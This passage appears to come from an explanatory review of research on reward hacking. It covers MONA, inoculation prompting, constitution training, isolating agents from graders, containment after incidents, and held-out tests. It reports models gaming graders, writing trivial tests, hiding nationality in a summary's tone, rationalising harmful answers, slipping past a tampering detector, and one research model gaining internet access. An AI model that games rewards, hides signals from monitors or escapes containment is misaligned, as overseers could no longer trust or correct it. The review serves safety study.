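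*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the published figures for neural network agents. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent hacked the reward in 91.5 percent of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7 percent. With MONA, it hacked the reward in 0 percent and behaved as intended in 99.9 percent. The overseer's forecasts came from a policy that already behaved correctly, so this was close to the best case. When the researchers added noise to the forecasts, the agent had to look further ahead to finish the task, but even with a lot of noise, it did good work without hacking at some planning horizons.

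They also trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older language model, to write tests for a programming problem and then a program that passed them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, such as ones that all had the same answer. Its programs scored well on these and badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured score but wrote better programs.

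In another task, a model had to remove an applicant's nationality from a loan application and then decide on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

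### What the forecasts cost

MONA works only if the overseer forecasts a step's value without observing its result, because basing approval on results brings back the incentive that MONA was meant to remove. In a variant of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model made the decision and the outcome determined the approval. The hidden signals returned, because a summary that steered the frozen copy led to better outcomes.

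This restriction also limits what the agent can learn. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a brilliant move that leading players at first took for a blunder. A human overseer would probably have given it a low rating. MONA can still exceed human performance in principle, since an agent that always chooses the best-rated step does at least as well as one that copies the expert whose judgement the ratings reflect. But where the reward measures the right thing, as in Go, ordinary training will usually do better. Farquhar and colleagues advise against using MONA on current systems, where they think developers can still detect hacks and correct the reward.

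MONA does not prevent reward hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program with the expected answers hard-coded. It could also gain approval by flattering the overseer or making a bad step sound sensible. Developers therefore have to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge, which becomes harder as agents become more capable.

Human forecasts for every step would be expensive, so Heath replaced the ideal overseer with one that learned from examples to distinguish intended behaviour from hacking. His best run had no hacking, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. He attributes the poor performance to too little training, as he trained the agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. An agent that rarely finishes the task has few chances to hack, so the result provides little evidence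 about whether learned approval is safe.

### Giving permission to hack

Training will sometimes reward a hack, and inoculation prompting is meant to limit what else the model learns from it. Developers include instructions during training that permit or request the hack, then remove them before people use the model. They hope the model learns to hack when asked, and doesn't come to treat cheating people as normal.

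Inoculation prompts, which give a model permission to exploit loopholes, greatly reduced the deception and sabotage in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models exploited a loophole on nearly every task with an inoculation prompt, and almost never after the researchers removed it.

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic used the method in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. It also cites work that found the method gave only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. Changing a model's general beliefs about hacking seems a poor substitute for the prompt. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), Jose and Stastny found that training a model on documents that presented hacking as acceptable didn't stop the misbehaviour from spreading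 once the model had learned to hack.

The main side effect of inoculation prompting is that misbehaviour can survive in situations that resemble training. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, used inoculation prompts while training models on examples of insecure code, obvious lies and a Hitler persona. The models behaved well on standard test questions but misbehaved when given the inoculation prompt again, or harmless prompts with a similar form, including some that meant the opposite. The effect was weaker when a model learned from its own answers or from examples that included reasoning. Company training probably includes both. These models learned by imitating examples, so the size of the effect after reinforcement learning is uncertain.

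A user can also bring the behaviour back by typing the inoculation prompt or something close to it. Africa and Holmes replaced the English prompt with an invented token that users cannot type and that developers delete before release. In a Qwen model trained on reckless sports advice, the English prompt produced misaligned answers 32 percent of the time with an existing version of the method and 0.1 percent of the time with theirs. The new version also worked on a set of reward hacks but failed on flattery and harassment. An attacker with access to the model's weights could recover part of the behaviour in two of the three models. Africa and Holmes conclude that the method hides the behaviour without deleting it.

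Inoculation does not change the incentive to tamper, since a model that can reach its grader would gain just as much by altering it. Training that keeps rewarding the hack also teaches the model less about the task. The method may change whether the model cheats when it has the opportunity but has not been given permission.

### Character training against a bad reward

Developers also train models to follow a written description of good character, often called a constitution. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested whether the effects of such training last when later training rewards breaking the rules. They taught gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight OpenAI model, five rules, including never to game an evaluation. They then trained it further in programming environments that rewarded hacking.

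The character-trained models still learned to hack, including on a set of programming tasks with tests that contradicted the instructions, where the original model's hacking rate rose from 3 to 38 percent after this training. Devoting about a quarter of the training to questions that rewarded following the constitution made no difference. But on short writing tasks, which were unlike the training environments and had an obvious way to game the grade, the character-trained models hacked about half as often as the original model after the same training.

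A second experiment rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. Halfway through training, the character-trained models gave harmful answers to 60 percent of these requests and the original model to 82 percent, but by the end the rates were about the same. This fits the earlier calculation of how training favours a strategy that consistently gets more reward. Good character can make misbehaviour less likely at the start, but a reward that steadily favours misbehaviour eventually removes that advantage.

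In 92 percent of the character-trained models' harmful answers, the reasoning included an argument that their rules didn't apply, for instance because a home-made blade was "just a small weapon", so the models hadn't simply forgotten the rules. The figure for the original model was 34 percent. A monitor could look for such arguments, but after the programming experiment, automated monitors caught fewer of the character-trained models' hacks on one of two benchmarks. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that these models hacked on tasks where hacks were harder to spot, which needn't mean that they were trying to hide.

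These results come from one small model, and every programming environment in the training was hackable. When AI companies train models, most environments are presumably sound, so a model's character might hold up better.

### Keeping the agent away from the grader

Developers can also run the grader on a separate system that the agent cannot reach, which prevents the agent from altering the grading code directly. The grader must still read what the agent submits, so the agent can mislead it through the submission or a falsified record.

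Modern training runs are so large that even a rare gap in the separation between agents and their grader matters. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a run that produced over 100 million attempts at tasks in four weeks. If agents got into the grader once in a million attempts, this would happen about 100 times in such a run, and training would reinforce what they did. Reflection AI describes sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) with controlled network access, and Gray Swan tested the model for reward hacking before its release.

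OpenAI tightened its containment after the July attack and another incident in September, when a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company reports pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

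Those 35 seconds start when someone gives the order to stop. After the June alert, staff let the run continue, so a faster stop would not have helped. Cutting off internet access doesn't by itself protect internal services. Containment makes tampering less likely to succeed, which can deter an agent able to earn reward honestly. It won't deter an agent whose task is impossible, so developers also need to find and remove impossible tasks.

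### What selection leaves behind

Developers who see tampering usually train against it, which may stop the tampering or only hide it from them. Uesato and colleagues saw it become hidden after they trained a network to detect tampering in REALab. The network caught every episode of tampering by an agent that was new to it. They then penalised another new agent whenever the network flagged possible tampering, and ended the episode if the estimated probability of tampering passed 50 percent. This agent eventually learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered without triggering the cut-off in 46 percent of episodes.

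That agent's training reinforced the tampering that the detector missed and penalised the rest, so the agent needed no wish to deceive anyone. In the loan task, a monitor penalised any mention of nationality and the model learned to convey it through tone, but the penalty probably didn't cause this concealment. The model also conveyed nationality covertly when the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so that it rewarded explicit mentions. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality.

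Redwood Research is more concerned about a change in the model's goals. If developers train against models that take a reward honestly offered in a test, later models may merely stop believing the offer, or training may favour a model that seeks influence, which is harder to notice. Developers in a race could then choose between releasing a visibly misaligned model, training harder against the warning signs, and falling behind.

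Suppose that of 100 possible models, 50 are sound, 40 tamper openly and 10 would tamper only when nobody could tell. If a developer discards the 40 open tamperers, 10 of the remaining 60 models, or about 17%, are hidden tamperers. If the developer instead trains the 40 until they stop, and half of them learn only to hide it, 30% of the 100 models are hidden tamperers. These numbers are invented, but they show why rejecting a model is safer than training it to pass. However, rejection is expensive, and if every training run produces an open tamperer, the developer has nothing to release.

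No experiment has yet shown a frontier model moving from openly seeking reward to patiently pursuing influence. The REALab result shows that concealment can arise without this change of motive, so better concealment alone would not prove that the change had happened.

### Tests kept out of training

Developers can keep some of their best tests out of training and use them only to judge the finished model, so that training can't directly teach the model to pass them. Uesato and colleagues suggest using a tampering detector this way to decide whether to release a system. With inoculation prompting, developers can also test whether the model still hacks after they remove the permission to do so. Redwood Research would treat any remaining hacking as evidence of misalignment.

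A held-out test still has to include the situations in which a model misbehaves. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, and it behaved well when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip. When the user was bored on a fishing trip, it gave misaligned answers 8.7 percent of the time. They also trained models on insecure code and then on as many as 10,000 examples of good conversation. These models also passed the standard tests but misbehaved when a request resembled that code. A clean result therefore reveals little about a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks unless the test includes such tasks.

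A held-out test also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose a test catches 90 percent of hidden tamperers, and a developer retrains and retests after every failure. If each retraining produces another hidden tamperer and the results are independent, there is a 65 percent chance that one will pass within ten attempts. The developer will then have selected a model for passing the test without training on it. Redwood Research adds that other changes to training could teach a model to avoid detection in general, and concludes that developers need to understand why a change improved the test results before relying on those results.
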